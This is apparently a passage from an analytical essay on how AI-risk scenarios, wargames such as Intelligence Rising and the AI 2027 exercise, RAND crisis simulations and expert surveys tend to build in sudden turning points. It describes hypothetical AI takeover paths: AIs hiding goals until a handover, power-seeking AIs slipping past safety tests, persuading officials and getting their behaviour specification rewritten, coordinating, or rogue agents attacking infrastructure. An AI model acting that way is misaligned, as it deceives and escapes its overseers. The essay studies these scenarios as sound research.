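Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They let AI advance at an agreed pace until the mid-2030s, then pause at roughly the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment under close guard. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons,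 while human governments continue to make policy.

The team applied the equilibrium test to every country except America, which makes only good decisions "by narrative fiat". China and the others follow their own interests and cheat when cheating benefits them. The plan assumes that China hides 1.5 per cent of its chips, and the team calculates that a secret project this small would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan is meant to finish within a decade or two. Its timetable is therefore based partly on an argument about incentives, although in *Additional Research for Plan A* the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

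Plan A does depend on a decisive moment, but people bring it about. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their interview with Kokotajlo, refer to a decision that an American president faces in 2028 or 2029. Almost everything that follows in the scenario depends on that decision, because if the president decides differently, the world continues towards superintelligence in 2030.

Kokotajlo expects the agreement to be much less sudden than a treaty signing. He compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly although they didn't trust each other. The plan is also meant to avoid a point of no return. If the agreement fails, the countries are supposed to destroy the data centres they have built since it began, so that a new race would start from roughly where the old one stopped.

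Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a stress test can't assume the political change on which the policy depends. This is a strong objection to Plan A as a forecast but a weaker one to it as a recommendation, since anyone who gives advice has to describe what would happen if people took it. But the plan needs America to stay wise for more than ten years, and a story that assumes this can't show whether American politics would allow it. The authors exempted only America from the question "what happens next?", and a reader of the announcement raised it by asking why presidential candidates competing to sound tough on AI wouldn't just promise to take over the AI companies.

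Plan A's authors are open about their uncertainty. According to Rodriguez and Cox, they give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Friedman reports that they also estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, which is equivalent to a constant risk of about 6 per cent a year. Much of the danger therefore comes in the years after the president's decision, even though that decision may be the plan's most dramatic moment.

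The handover to AIs around 2040 is a second decisive moment. If the AIs have been hiding their goals, this is probably the point of no return, and the guards and tests of the previous decade will have failed. Soon after the handover, the AIs begin an intelligence explosion, in which they rapidly make themselves more intelligent. Alexander says this timing is "just for narrative flow", and people should let the AIs wait until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe.

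Authors rarely admit so plainly that they chose a date to suit the story. Alexander was speaking for himself, and only about the date of an event in a hopeful scenario. His admission shows that even a team with a method for checking its scenarios can time an event to suit the plot, but it doesn't make the plan wrong.

How definite an ending looks can also depend on how much work authors put into it. In an online discussion, one of the AI Futures Project authors explained that the shorter scenarios published with Plan A, such as Plan S, in which people try to hold back superintelligence for much longer, received less detail and trailed off ambiguously. The team had simply spent less time on them, but a reader who noticed that only the main scenario reaches a clear conclusion might think the team expected the others to end inconclusively.

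### Choosing several futures before writing them

Some institutions choose a set of futures first and write the stories afterwards. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. It arranges the scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

The selection behind those two axes was more elaborate. The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. This gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team looked at pairs and triplets of answers, discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future. This method is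 called morphological analysis. The team then wrote the stories year by year, with feedback from 20 experts.

Building scenarios from combinations of factors makes it harder to pick a future just because it has a good plot, but the team still had to use its judgement at each step. One of the original 25 factors was a sudden takeoff, in which a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to having superintelligence in less than a month. The team left it out of the final nine because it thought a sudden takeoff would matter mostly by making misalignment more likely. The combinations therefore didn't directly compare sudden and slow versions of the same future. The team also left out futures with powerful open models (which anyone can download) and no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible but less useful for planning, so readers may come to think that open models lead to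 misuse more often than the team believes.

One team first assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Some reviewers thought a long, cautious rivalry was possible, so the team wrote both endings. This is limited evidence that scenario authors can default to a sharp event and that reviewers can correct them.

The centre's scenarios each have two endings, which share the same early text until what the centre calls "a distinctive event". In Plateau, this event is a single training run in 2027, for which the leading company uses five times as much computing power as anyone has used for a public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model to the public, and criminals use altered copies for a wave of cyberattacks.

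The two-ending format makes this run look more decisive than it is. Whether a bigger run produces a much better AI depends on facts about the technology that were true before the run began. If the company had cancelled it, another company might have made the same discovery a year later. The bad ending also depends on the rival publishing its model and on a research group breaking the safeguards in December 2027. The branch point is a convenient place to compare two futures, but a policymaker would be wrong to concentrate on that one run.

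The British government's scenarios avoid branch points by describing the world in a particular year. In 2023, officials working on the first version of the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) chose five important uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They tested every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that didn't fit together, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update separates job losses from adoption, making six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. Slow Burn, for example, scores 1 for capability and 4 for security.

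Because these scenarios describe 2030 topic by topic, they don't need a climax. In the most extreme one, Take-Off, AI systems have hidden goals, control critical systems and can coordinate to cause severe harm, but they haven't launched a takeover. Stix and colleagues call this a state of vulnerability. The summary describes the conditions for a decisive defection without claiming that one will follow. But it includes little about how people came to give the AI systems so much control, so the scenario may contain several hidden turning points.

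The Government Office for Science also assumes that the British government does nothing new about AI, so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario. This is sensible in a planning tool, but it means the Office deliberately leaves out some of the resistance that Jedlička looks for. How gradual a scenario looks also depends on the year chosen. Slow Burn looks gradual in 2030, but its outlook for 2040 includes the risk that a slowdown could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough.

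Neither set of scenarios includes probabilities. Leaving them out fits the April 2026 review of AI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues, which describes the field's methods as immature. Few forecasts are old enough to check, and influential models lack independent validation. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario correctly predicted restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, which suggests that he is good at following trends, but nobody has a comparable record of predicting AI takeovers.

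Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask how a particular policy would change the odds. Language models drafted most of their review, and human researchers corrected it. The researchers found no consistent direction in the models' errors, but they watched for blind spots the models might share. If scenario writers adopt this method, good-story bias could be one of those blind spots, since models learn partly from fiction, and checking facts and citations wouldn't reveal it.

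### A form that puts the break in the middle

Instructions can build a turning point into a scenario before the author starts writing. The workshop guide *Your name's AGI scenario* gives participants 75 minutes to write a scenario about artificial general intelligence (AGI), with 35 minutes for the period before the first AGI and 40 for what comes after it. It suggests defining AGI as an AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task and is faster and cheaper.

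The guide tells participants to give their best guess rather than try to entertain or prove a point. But it also asks which actor will create AGI first, how far behind the others will be, and "How does the story end?" Someone who agrees with Yoshua Bengio that there may never be a moment when machines reach general intelligence would have to invent one or ignore half the form, and someone who expects events to remain unsettled for a century would still have to supply an ending.

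Kokotajlo described similar workshops, in which participants had three hours to write and the organisers then taped the scenarios to a wall, from fastest to slowest. He found this a good way to start conversations, because two people could find exactly where their scenarios diverged. A common format helps with this. But if most of the scenarios changed abruptly when AGI arrived, that would be poor evidence that the participants expected an abrupt change, because the form may have led them to write one. The organisers could test the form's influence by giving half the participants a version divided into five-year periods and counting how many still put the biggest change at AGI's arrival.

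### End states without a plot

Cross-impact analysis lets analysts choose end states without writing a story. In one version, they list the possible states of several factors, score how strongly each state helps or hinders the states of the other factors, and keep only the combinations in which the scores support every state. The British officials did something similar when they tested each outcome against every other.

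Suppose the factors in the grid story are competition between AI companies (fierce or mild), government oversight (strong or weak), and who runs the grid (AI or people). In the table, a positive score favours the state at the top of the column, and a negative score favours its opposite. The numbers are only for illustration.

| If this is true | Fierce competition | Strong oversight | AI runs the grid |
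|---|---|---|---|
| Competition is fierce | – | −2 | +2 |
| Competition is mild | – | +2 | −2 |
| Oversight is strong | −2 | – | −1 |
| Oversight is weak | +2 | – | +1 |
| AI runs the grid | +1 | −1 | – |
| People run the grid | −1 | +1 | – |

The combination of fierce competition, strong oversight and a grid run by AI is inconsistent. Strong oversight contributes −2 to fierce competition and the AI-run grid contributes +1, for a total of −1, so mild competition scores higher. Only two of the eight possible combinations are consistent. One has fierce competition, weak oversight and a grid run by AI, with totals of +3, −3 and +3. The other has mild competition, strong oversight and a grid run by people, with totals of −3, +3 and −3.

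Finding these two futures didn't require anyone to imagine an event on a particular day, so the method can't produce an invented turning point. The scores can still be biased, since an analyst who has just read *AI 2027* might give competition a stronger effect on oversight than the evidence supports. The choice of factors can also bias the results. If the table leaves out courts, for example, no scenario can include a court that stops the handover.

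The method doesn't capture the order of events. Suppose the country starts with mild competition, strong oversight and people running the grid, and then a foreign rival makes competition fierce. The scores now favour both a return to mild competition, at −3, and a weakening of oversight, at −1. If oversight holds until competition cools, the country returns to where it started. If oversight weakens first, fierce competition becomes self-sustaining, and the country ends up with AI running the grid. The outcome depends on which changes first, but the table of scores doesn't show that, or whether the change takes a weekend or twelve years.

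## Wargames and tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, no single author chooses the order of events. One person writing the grid story decides what the company, parliament, the engineers and the AI systems all do. If four people play these parts, the one playing parliament can start asking awkward questions in year three, and the one playing the engineers can refuse to retire.

Players in a wargame have little reason to help a plot along, because each wants something different. They can also keep their moves secret. A scenario writer knows what the AI is planning and has to pretend that the ministers in the story don't, whereas a player who doesn't know may ruin the plan by accident. Dice can introduce the shocks that a writer leaves out by always choosing the most likely next step. Organisers can run the same game many times and count how often it ends in an AI takeover.

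Players sometimes depart from the familiar plot. Someone who helps run AI exercises wrote online about a game in which all the AIs were misaligned but refused to make themselves more intelligent, because they doubted that they could control the resulting superintelligences. In another game, reported secondhand, a Western AI was aligned, but none of the other players knew it. Whenever the Western players tried to find out what it could do, it said that it was holding back, and they assumed that it was misaligned. Its player later explained that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

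Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, two American specialists in wargaming, have argued that wargames work partly because players live through a story and make decisions in it. When players' plans conflict, someone has to decide what happens, which wargamers call adjudication. These decisions may rest on rules, dice or a facilitator's judgement. A facilitator who expects a certain ending can bring it about through a series of small rulings, each of which seems reasonable.

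### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two for governments (such as the United States and China) and two for technology companies (such as Microsoft and Tencent). A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

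Each turn covers two years. Each team picks any two policy actions it can think of and divides its research effort among projects on a chart of future technologies. Teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then works out all the results together, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, and often a dice roll.

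The highest level on the chart is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Several teams often reach it together on the final turn, for example because someone has published or stolen a breakthrough. Each team then rolls separately to see whether its AI is safe, and the story ends badly if any of the AIs is unsafe.

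In one way, this improves on scenarios with a single leading AI, because nobody wrote the tie into the story in advance and it shows that a race need not have one winner. But the safety rolls on the last turn still decide the outcome in a single moment, and spreading power among more teams makes that moment more dangerous. If each AI has a 0.8 chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 0.8 with one team, 0.64 with two and 0.41 with four.

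Rolling separately for each AI also treats their failures as independent. Teams in the game sometimes share safety research, so their AIs would probably tend to be safe or unsafe together. If they were always safe or unsafe together, a single roll would decide the outcome for every team, and the chance of a good ending would be 0.8 regardless of the number of teams. The rule also makes it hard for three safe AIs to contain an unsafe one.

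The teams represent governments and companies, so a die determines whether an AI is dangerous. No player has to work out the AI's goals, why it would act at that point, or how it would win. The roll is a reasonable way to express uncertainty about whether alignment has worked, but it isn't evidence that AIs would defect suddenly.

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the facilitator typically still rolls dice to decide how the story ends even when the teams have agreed to slow down until they can verify safety with very high confidence and nobody has tried to cheat. They call it unacceptable that humanity's survival should depend on dice. They mean this as a warning about the real world, but the dependence on dice in the game is also a consequence of their rules.

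### How the last turn changes what players do

In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered teams the option of delaying their most advanced AI. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to delay, although many players were already worried about AI risk when they arrived. Some groups paused development earlier, before anyone could build such a system, and this often led to a better ending.

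A team in a wargame gains nothing by waiting on the final turn, because there is no next year in which to release a safer system. Suppose that a company that releases an AI too early gains 3 points immediately and loses 1 point in every later turn, as customers leave and governments retaliate. With five turns still to come, the company would lose 2 points overall, so it should wait. On the last turn, it would gain 3 points and lose none. Companies in a real race might also fail to stop at the last moment, but they seldom know which turn is their last.

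Repeating the games can show what players do under these rules, but not what they would do under other rules, because every game had a final turn. Suppose 40 independent games reached the choice, and the chance of a delay was 7 per cent in each. The chance of seeing no delays would be 0.93^40, or about 0.05, so 40 games without a delay would be enough to suggest that players rarely delay under these rules.

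An optional rule called the defection check covers cheating by governments and companies rather than by AIs. After the teams sign a treaty to slow AI down or develop it jointly, the facilitator asks each team in secret whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is easier if the teams have put little effort into verification. Only a few games produced such a treaty, but in most of those at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated.

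One strength of the check is that the chance of a breakdown depends on what the players did beforehand. But it replaces years of small evasions with one question, which may give players the idea of cheating. Frequent cheating also doesn't mean that the players were especially treacherous. If each of four teams independently has a 20 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 0.59.

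Players also created sharp turning points without dice rolls. In quite a few games, the side that was falling behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Running the games made Gruetzemacher and colleagues much more worried about such a war. There is an argument for this turning point, since a government might well attack if it believed it was about to lose its independence permanently. But the argument depends on the government expecting the first powerful AI to decide the contest, and victory conditions encourage players to expect that. The turning point is also a human decision to start a war rather than an AI defection.

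### What the facilitators brought to the game

The three facilitators helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the games and wrote up the results. They admit to pushing the narrative in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. They also compared notes regularly, so their impressions of the 43 games aren't independent of one another.

The game's designers had already written some of what they observed into the rules, under which companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. In most games, governments failed to keep up with the companies. A score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and in one typical pattern falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn as these problems accumulate. The rules of a single game can therefore build in both a gradual decline and a decisive ending.

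The choice of teams also matters. In early games, the designers tried including actors who neither did advanced AI research nor governed it directly. These players had few useful actions and rarely changed the outcome. That may be realistic, but it may also reflect a game in which most influence comes from AI research. A trade union, for example, could stop a company from taking over an electricity grid without having a data centre. Leaving out unions, courts and voters removes most of the resistance that Jedlička looks for in gradual scenarios.

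The designers also made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to realise that progress might be faster than they expected, and a short timetable kept world politics familiar throughout the game. By 2024 they thought this pace had been surprisingly accurate. They were right to take fast progress seriously, but they hadn't chosen the pace as a forecast. A fast game also gives institutions fewer turns to weaken or recover.

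Facilitators were supposed to complete a form after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. For the rest, the findings depend largely on memory, and a game that ended in nuclear war is probably easier to remember than one that petered out. On the form, facilitators had to list the key events of the early, middle, late and end stages and rank themes such as military action and espionage, so completing it would have meant arranging a messy game into something like a plot.

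Players did frequently object to one story, in which a single company becomes rich enough to control everything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this objection as a possible misconception, citing the power of the East India Company in the 1700s, but they allow that the players may have been realistic. If the purpose of a game is to correct its designers' assumptions, a recurring objection deserves more weight than this. The organisers could have run some games in which governments broke up any company that grew too powerful, to see whether the endings changed.

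Intelligence Rising is a game designed mainly for teaching. Its designers report that playing it made transformative AI seem more possible to participants, partly because it gave them a concrete path from the present to a very different world. This may correct a lack of imagination, but spending an afternoon picturing that world may also inflate players' estimates of how likely it is, as happened in the experiments on imagined outcomes.

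### The AI Futures Project exercise

The AI Futures Project built an exercise around its scenario *AI 2027*. The group says it has run the exercise more than 30 times, for groups including AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. It works for eight to fourteen people and takes about four hours. Play starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy.

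Most games end with superintelligence, but the endings otherwise vary. In some, governments barely react and the leading company takes power. The AI follows human intentions in some games and not in others. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated into a world war. This variety is good evidence that the players affect the outcome, since the same opening doesn't always lead to an AI takeover.

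The game's organisers expect governments to consider extreme measures only after April 2027, so starting then makes sense if the aim is to give players important decisions. But one version begins only about nine months before superintelligence is due, so players can't discover a decline in which ministries hand over their decisions across twelve years.

Resemblances between the games and *AI 2027* are also weak evidence for either. *AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen exercises, and the exercise now begins with events from the scenario. One player's idea in an early game could have entered the scenario and then become part of the opening for everyone who played later.

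A participant who played two versions of the exercise wrote online in 2026 that they had opposite results. In the first, the American government was competent and very worried about AI, as in Plan A. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", China was the competent and worried government. The other players tried to act as they expected the real companies, governments and campaigners would, and the AIs won easily.

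The participant explained that America has far more to bargain with. If America proposes a pause, China gains from almost any agreement that gives it a share of the future, because otherwise it will probably lose the race. China can't offer much to an America that is ahead and isn't worried about a takeover. In the game, China couldn't even persuade friendly countries such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they feared opposing the United States. Another person involved thought China could have bargained more aggressively and wanted to try again.

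These results fit the idea that a turning point should move when its premises change. In both versions, the decisive question was whether the leading country would agree to pause, and the ending changed when a different government wanted a pause. But the comparison includes only one game of each version. In "Optimal China", the person playing the AIs also drew the AIs' goals from a distribution that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. If the first game used a similar draw, luck could account for some of the difference. For example, if a draw produced dangerous goals half the time, two games would get different kinds of AI half the time, whatever the governments did.

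Drawing the AI's goals at random is still a good rule, since the other players can't assume the AI will betray them just because that is the usual plot. In this game, the AI sought power but also had some ethical constraints. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mostly checked for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway.

### Influence without a strike

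The AIs in "Optimal China" gained power without a sudden attack. The participant concluded that AIs can in effect take over by persuasion quite early in the game, when they are very persuasive but not yet superhuman. Past a certain level of ability, everyone important needs an AI adviser, and the AIs can use any conflict between humans to get what they want. They can also persuade people to rewrite the document that specifies how the AI should behave, turning a fairly obedient AI into a dangerous one.

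This is closer to a gradual scenario than to the ending of *AI 2027*, although the same group designed the exercise. The point of no return probably came when the officials had begun to rely on their advisers, and a record of dramatic events would miss it. A game can therefore produce a quiet loss of control when players have a way to cause one.

The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. This is hard to test in a game because no player has superhuman powers of persuasion. Either the AI's player has to persuade the others in the ordinary way, which may understate the danger, or the facilitator has to rule that an official believed the AI. Such a ruling reflects the facilitator's own view of persuasion. Someone who had played this exercise, which lasted more than six hours, and another that lasted 90 minutes complained that both depended on quick rulings by an overworked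 facilitator. This player had learned about as much from the shorter game as from the longer one.

### Can a few players stand for millions of AIs?

A commenter on the participant's account of the game objected that the game had too few AIs. The commenter expected an AI's goals to come mostly from the instructions and software people put around it, rather than from the trained model. Two copies of the same model could then have different goals, and there might be thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. Using between one and four AIs would greatly reduce that variety.

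People involved in the game replied that it did include many AIs, but that a few groups held most of the power. In the game, OpenAI's data centres ran a huge number of AIs with essentially the same instructions. These made up 20 per cent of all AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions had about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The remaining AIs could cause trouble and issue warnings but had little power of their own.

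This is a good reason to give large factions most of the weight in a battle over resources, but a weaker one for leaving small factions out of a story about a secret plan, because a warning can change the outcome without much computing power. In *AI 2027*, one older model's suspicions set off the crisis over Agent-4. A game in which minor AIs seldom speak will tend to make secret plans succeed.

It is also uncertain whether a large faction would act as one. AIs with the same instructions might still disagree if one advises a minister and another advises the minister's rival. In this game, AIs with different instructions often came into conflict. During a power struggle at an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the instructions. The organisers also tried to represent wider access to AI. In one phase, a single AI that the public couldn't use had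 nearly half the world's computing power and was far ahead of the others, but in another phase the public had the best models too. The public's AIs made little difference to the outcome, though one respondent thought they might have mattered if there had been a pause.

If one person plays all the AIs in a faction, those AIs coordinate perfectly and without any effort. In the threshold model, coordination can turn several separate, detectable attempts into a single takeover. A game with one AI player therefore builds in one of the most important conditions for a sharp turning point.

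### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND's exercises start with the turning point. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes hundreds of simulations the organisation has run, built on "plausible crises and decision points". Usually, ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, often playing senior US government officials. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the group must agree on a recommendation to the President.

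*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, with 50 participants in all. The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second and last turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

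The organisers of these exercises write the second turn beforehand, so the players can't prevent it, and no dice are used. The crisis usually gets worse between turns, though it sometimes goes in an unexpected direction. This structure resembles a mystery, with a crime in the first act and the culprit revealed in the second. The exercise ends without establishing whether the AI wins. Instead, the players make recommendations and discuss what they would have done differently in the first turn.

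Uncertainty about who was behind the attack affected the players' decisions. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to stop it from spreading. They thought doing both would be very hard. A story that revealed the AI on the first page would have hidden this problem, so keeping the players ignorant made the exercise more informative.

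Another report titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which the crisis doesn't involve a rogue AI. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to general intelligence, and asks for government support.

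Players questioned the threshold, asking whether the company's claim was true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to take aggressive measures and bypass the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Belief in a turning point can therefore help produce one if it leads a government to rush.

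### What an acute start leaves out

RAND has a good reason to begin with a crisis. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of general intelligence are too uncertain for governments to address mainly in advance, and that policy will more likely develop in response to particular incidents. An exercise can show officials which information, equipment and plans they would want during an incident.

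But starting this way rules out several futures. Nobody can catch the agents in a laboratory, and the agents can't fail on their first attempt or decide that attacking isn't worth the risk. The exercise is also set only 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present, which leaves no time for engineers to retire or for ministries to forget how to work without AI. All four runs of Robot Insurgency had a rogue AI because the script included one, so they provide no evidence of how likely one is.

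The script also omits the explanation that a decisive defection needs. Players wanted to understand the agents' goals and psychology, partly so that they could communicate with them, but the scenario gave the agents no known motives. It also barely explained how the agents came to control so much. Someone who used the exercise as a forecast would be relying on a turning point that was deliberately left unexplained.

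Even so, the players came back to slow causes in their discussion. They thought the American government would be bad at shutting down particular machines and lacked a good list of which infrastructure to disconnect first. They wanted manual controls, backup systems and communications that a compromised network couldn't disrupt. A country loses such things gradually, through decisions that attract little attention. In some runs, the organisers also asked what people could have done before the attack to prevent it or limit the harm. An exercise could devote a whole session to that question, starting ten years earlier and letting players decide which backups to pay for.

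The table compares where the four games put the most important moment. The AI Futures Project's row describes its usual format.

| Exercise | Who settles the results | Where a turning point is most likely | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | A facilitator, with scores and dice | The final turn | Usually with safety rolls |
| AI Futures Project | A facilitator's rulings | The months before superintelligence | Usually with superintelligence |
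| Robot Insurgency | A script written in advance | The opening attack and the news about its cause | With advice to the President |
| Two Moonshots | A script written in advance | The news about each country's progress | With advice to the President |

None of these games follows a slow decline over many years, so they can't test whether people would stop one. The absence of such declines from the games' records also isn't evidence of how likely slow declines are.

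### Designs that would test for the bias

Organisers could find out how much the rules contribute by changing one rule at a time. Policy wargamers already have a format for this, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an "alternative conditions" game. Organisers vary the circumstances and compare the resulting decisions.

The easiest rule to change is the final roll. Suppose a five-turn game ends with two safety rolls, each with a 0.8 chance of success, so that the chance of a good ending is 0.64. The organisers could instead roll once at the end of every turn, with an 8.5 per cent chance of disaster each time. The chance of avoiding disaster would still be about 0.64 (0.915^5), but the danger would be spread across the whole game. They could also make some of the failures small, so that players could learn from them.

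Hiding the last turn would also help. If the organizers roll a die after each turn and end the game at the first six, the game lasts six turns on average and nobody can plan for the last one. Teams that released an unsafe AI would then know they might face the consequences in later turns. If far more teams waited than in games with a fixed ending, the fixed ending had been causing much of the recklessness.

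Start dates are just as easy to vary. Some groups could begin nine months before the organisers expect superintelligence, others three years before, and others ten. In the longer scenarios, each turn would have to cover more time, or the game would take days. If the crisis always came in the last hour of play, whatever the date in the story, the session's timetable would be the likely cause. A crisis that came whenever one AI gained a large lead over its rivals, even in the second hour, would be better evidence that the lead caused it.

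Several people should play the AIs, with different private goals and no automatic alliance. They would have to find a way to communicate, decide whether to trust one another, and risk being reported. Half the groups could play this version, and in the other half one person could play all the AIs. If takeovers were as common and as sudden with several players as with one, the objection that *AI 2027* depends on a small cast would be weaker. If most joint plans failed, writers would need to explain much more carefully how their AIs coordinate.

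The people who judge the outcomes should not have run the games. Larger wargames sometimes use a "white cell", a separate group that only adjudicates, and a second group could read the records afterwards. These readers would estimate the chance, as of the end of each turn, that humans could still regain control. They should see the moves without the facilitator's closing narrative, which might make the ending seem inevitable.

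Their estimates would give a simple measure of how sharp a turning point was, which is the largest single fall as a share of the total fall. Suppose the chance of regaining control goes from 0.9 to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.2 in one game, and from 0.9 to 0.7, then 0.5, then 0.2 in another. The chance falls by 0.7 in both games, but the largest single fall accounts for 71 per cent of that in the first and 43 per cent in the second. Readers could disagree about the exact probabilities and still agree that the first game had a sharper break.

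An organiser could compare 20 games that have a final safety roll with 20 that don't, about as many in total as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran in four years. Suppose the readers found a sharp break in 16 of the games with the roll and eight of the games without it. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, so the roll would probably be creating some of the turning points. It would then make sense to study the eight sharp breaks in games without the roll, because the players produced them without that rule.

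## How written turning points compare with expert expectations and events

Surveys can ask experts what kind of catastrophe they expect without giving them a crisis to solve, but most surveys about AI risk have asked only how likely a catastrophe is. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, for example) at about 20 per cent, while technical AI researchers put it at about 7 per cent. These figures don't show how quickly respondents expected such a catastrophe to unfold.

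Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked the more useful question. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how probable each of these causes was:

- One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
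- Several AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, as in the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence, as in Christiano's first part.
- AI makes a war between humans much worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10 per cent or less each. Median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

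These researchers gave much less weight to a takeover by one AI than a reader of the best-known scenarios might expect. On average they gave it 15 to 18 per cent, and 69 per cent of them had lowered their estimate since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues note that some may have done so only because they came to think another catastrophe would happen first.

But the survey sorted catastrophes by cause, and any of these causes can produce a sharp turning point. A war, for example, can start suddenly. Every scenario except the third could easily result from a sudden act, and the average probabilities of those four add up to at least 60 per cent. The respondents may therefore have expected a sharp break in most catastrophes while doubting that a single AI would cause it. The categories also overlap. *AI 2027* has a leading AI that seeks influence during an arms race, so two people who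 expected something like it could have chosen different answers. Clarke and colleagues advised readers to treat the results only as signposts.

### What 272 experts rated in 2025

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger survey, which shows how hard it is to find out what shape a catastrophe would take. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years. The worst was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

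If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, 21 per cent from weapons and cyberattacks, and 18 per cent from the centralisation of power. The first category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and ordinary malfunctions, so an expert could rate it highly without expecting AI systems to defect.

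In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have imagined different causal paths to the same level of harm. When rating the centralisation of power, for example, one expert might picture a coup and another twenty years of company mergers, and the published percentage combines their answers.

Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may have found catastrophic security failures easier to picture than gradual social and economic change, which could have skewed the ratings. Students in the experiment on imagined diseases had the same problem, judging an illness less likely if its symptoms were hard to picture. One hint of this is that overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th out of 24 risks for severity, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most. However, only experts who knew about a risk rated its severity, so the difference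 may come from who was answering. The five-year limit also leaves little room for a decline like the one in the grid story, which takes twelve years.

When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic precautions, they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 9 per cent, eight percentage points lower than without that assumption. The chance was still 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment, and 11 per cent for the centralisation of power. The experts evidently thought that slow, structural harms could be as serious as a takeover.

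Combining the percentages into a forecast would be a mistake. Under business as usual, 18 of the risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If these catastrophes were independent, the chance of at least one would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 0.85. Saeri and colleagues say that the study didn't assess this joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. They also note that specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

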